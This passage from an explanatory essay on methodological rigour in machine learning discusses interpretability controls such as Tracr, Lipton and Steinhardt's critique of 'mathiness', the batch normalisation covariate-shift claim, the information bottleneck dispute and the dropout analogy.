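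The second check applies to this study too. A brain is not a designed chip that runs one instruction at a time, and removing parts may reveal more about an organ with specialised regions. The study therefore shows that clear, repeatable structure is not enough to establish that a method has found the mechanism, but not that these methods fail on brains. Similar controls now exist for neural networks. In 2023 DeepMind researchers released Tracr, which converts short, readable programs into transformer weights, so that others can test their methods on networks with known workings.

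### When mathematics only impresses

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complain that many papers use mathematics to impress readers rather than clarify an argument. They call this "mathiness", a term from the economist Paul Romer. They also object to papers that present speculation as explanation and to technical terms that suggest more than anyone has shown.

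One of their examples is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activity inside a network and speeds up training. Its inventors said in 2015 that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the way each layer's inputs change as earlier layers learn. The phrase sounded like an established cause, and many later papers repeated it as one. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues ran the sixth check, which could have been run in 2015. They added noise that made those inputs change more, and the networks still trained about as well as with ordinary batch normalisation.

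The complaint fits only part of the 2017 bottleneck paper. The paper defined mutual information precisely enough for critics to prove that the reported fall in it could not be real. Its argument from diffusing weights to forgotten inputs was weaker. There, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used the language of statistical physics but left the rigorous analysis for elsewhere. One way to spot decorative mathematics is to remove an equation and check whether any prediction changes.

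Defenders of loose analogies reply that hypotheses have to come from somewhere, and that demanding proof at the start would have prevented good work. The bottleneck dispute partly supports them, because it led to the discovery of clustering in noisy networks, exact measurements in networks with limited precision, and a corrected theorem. Simon and colleagues use mechanics this way, as a guide to what a theory of learning might need, such as solvable cases and simple empirical laws.

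An analogy can be useful for suggesting a hypothesis without being evidence that the hypothesis is true. It is also hard to know how often such suggestions succeed, because people remember the successful ones. When others mistake a suggestion for a finding, it can do serious harm. Geiger notes that by 2020 the 2017 paper had been cited more than 700 times but had not yet passed peer review.

Lipton and Steinhardt accept some speculation, and they praise the 2014 paper on dropout, which compares switching off random units to sexual reproduction. Sex shuffles genes, so a gene does better if it works well with many different genes. Dropout similarly forces each unit to be useful without relying on particular other units. The paper keeps this comparison in a section labelled as motivation and tests dropout by training networks with and without it.
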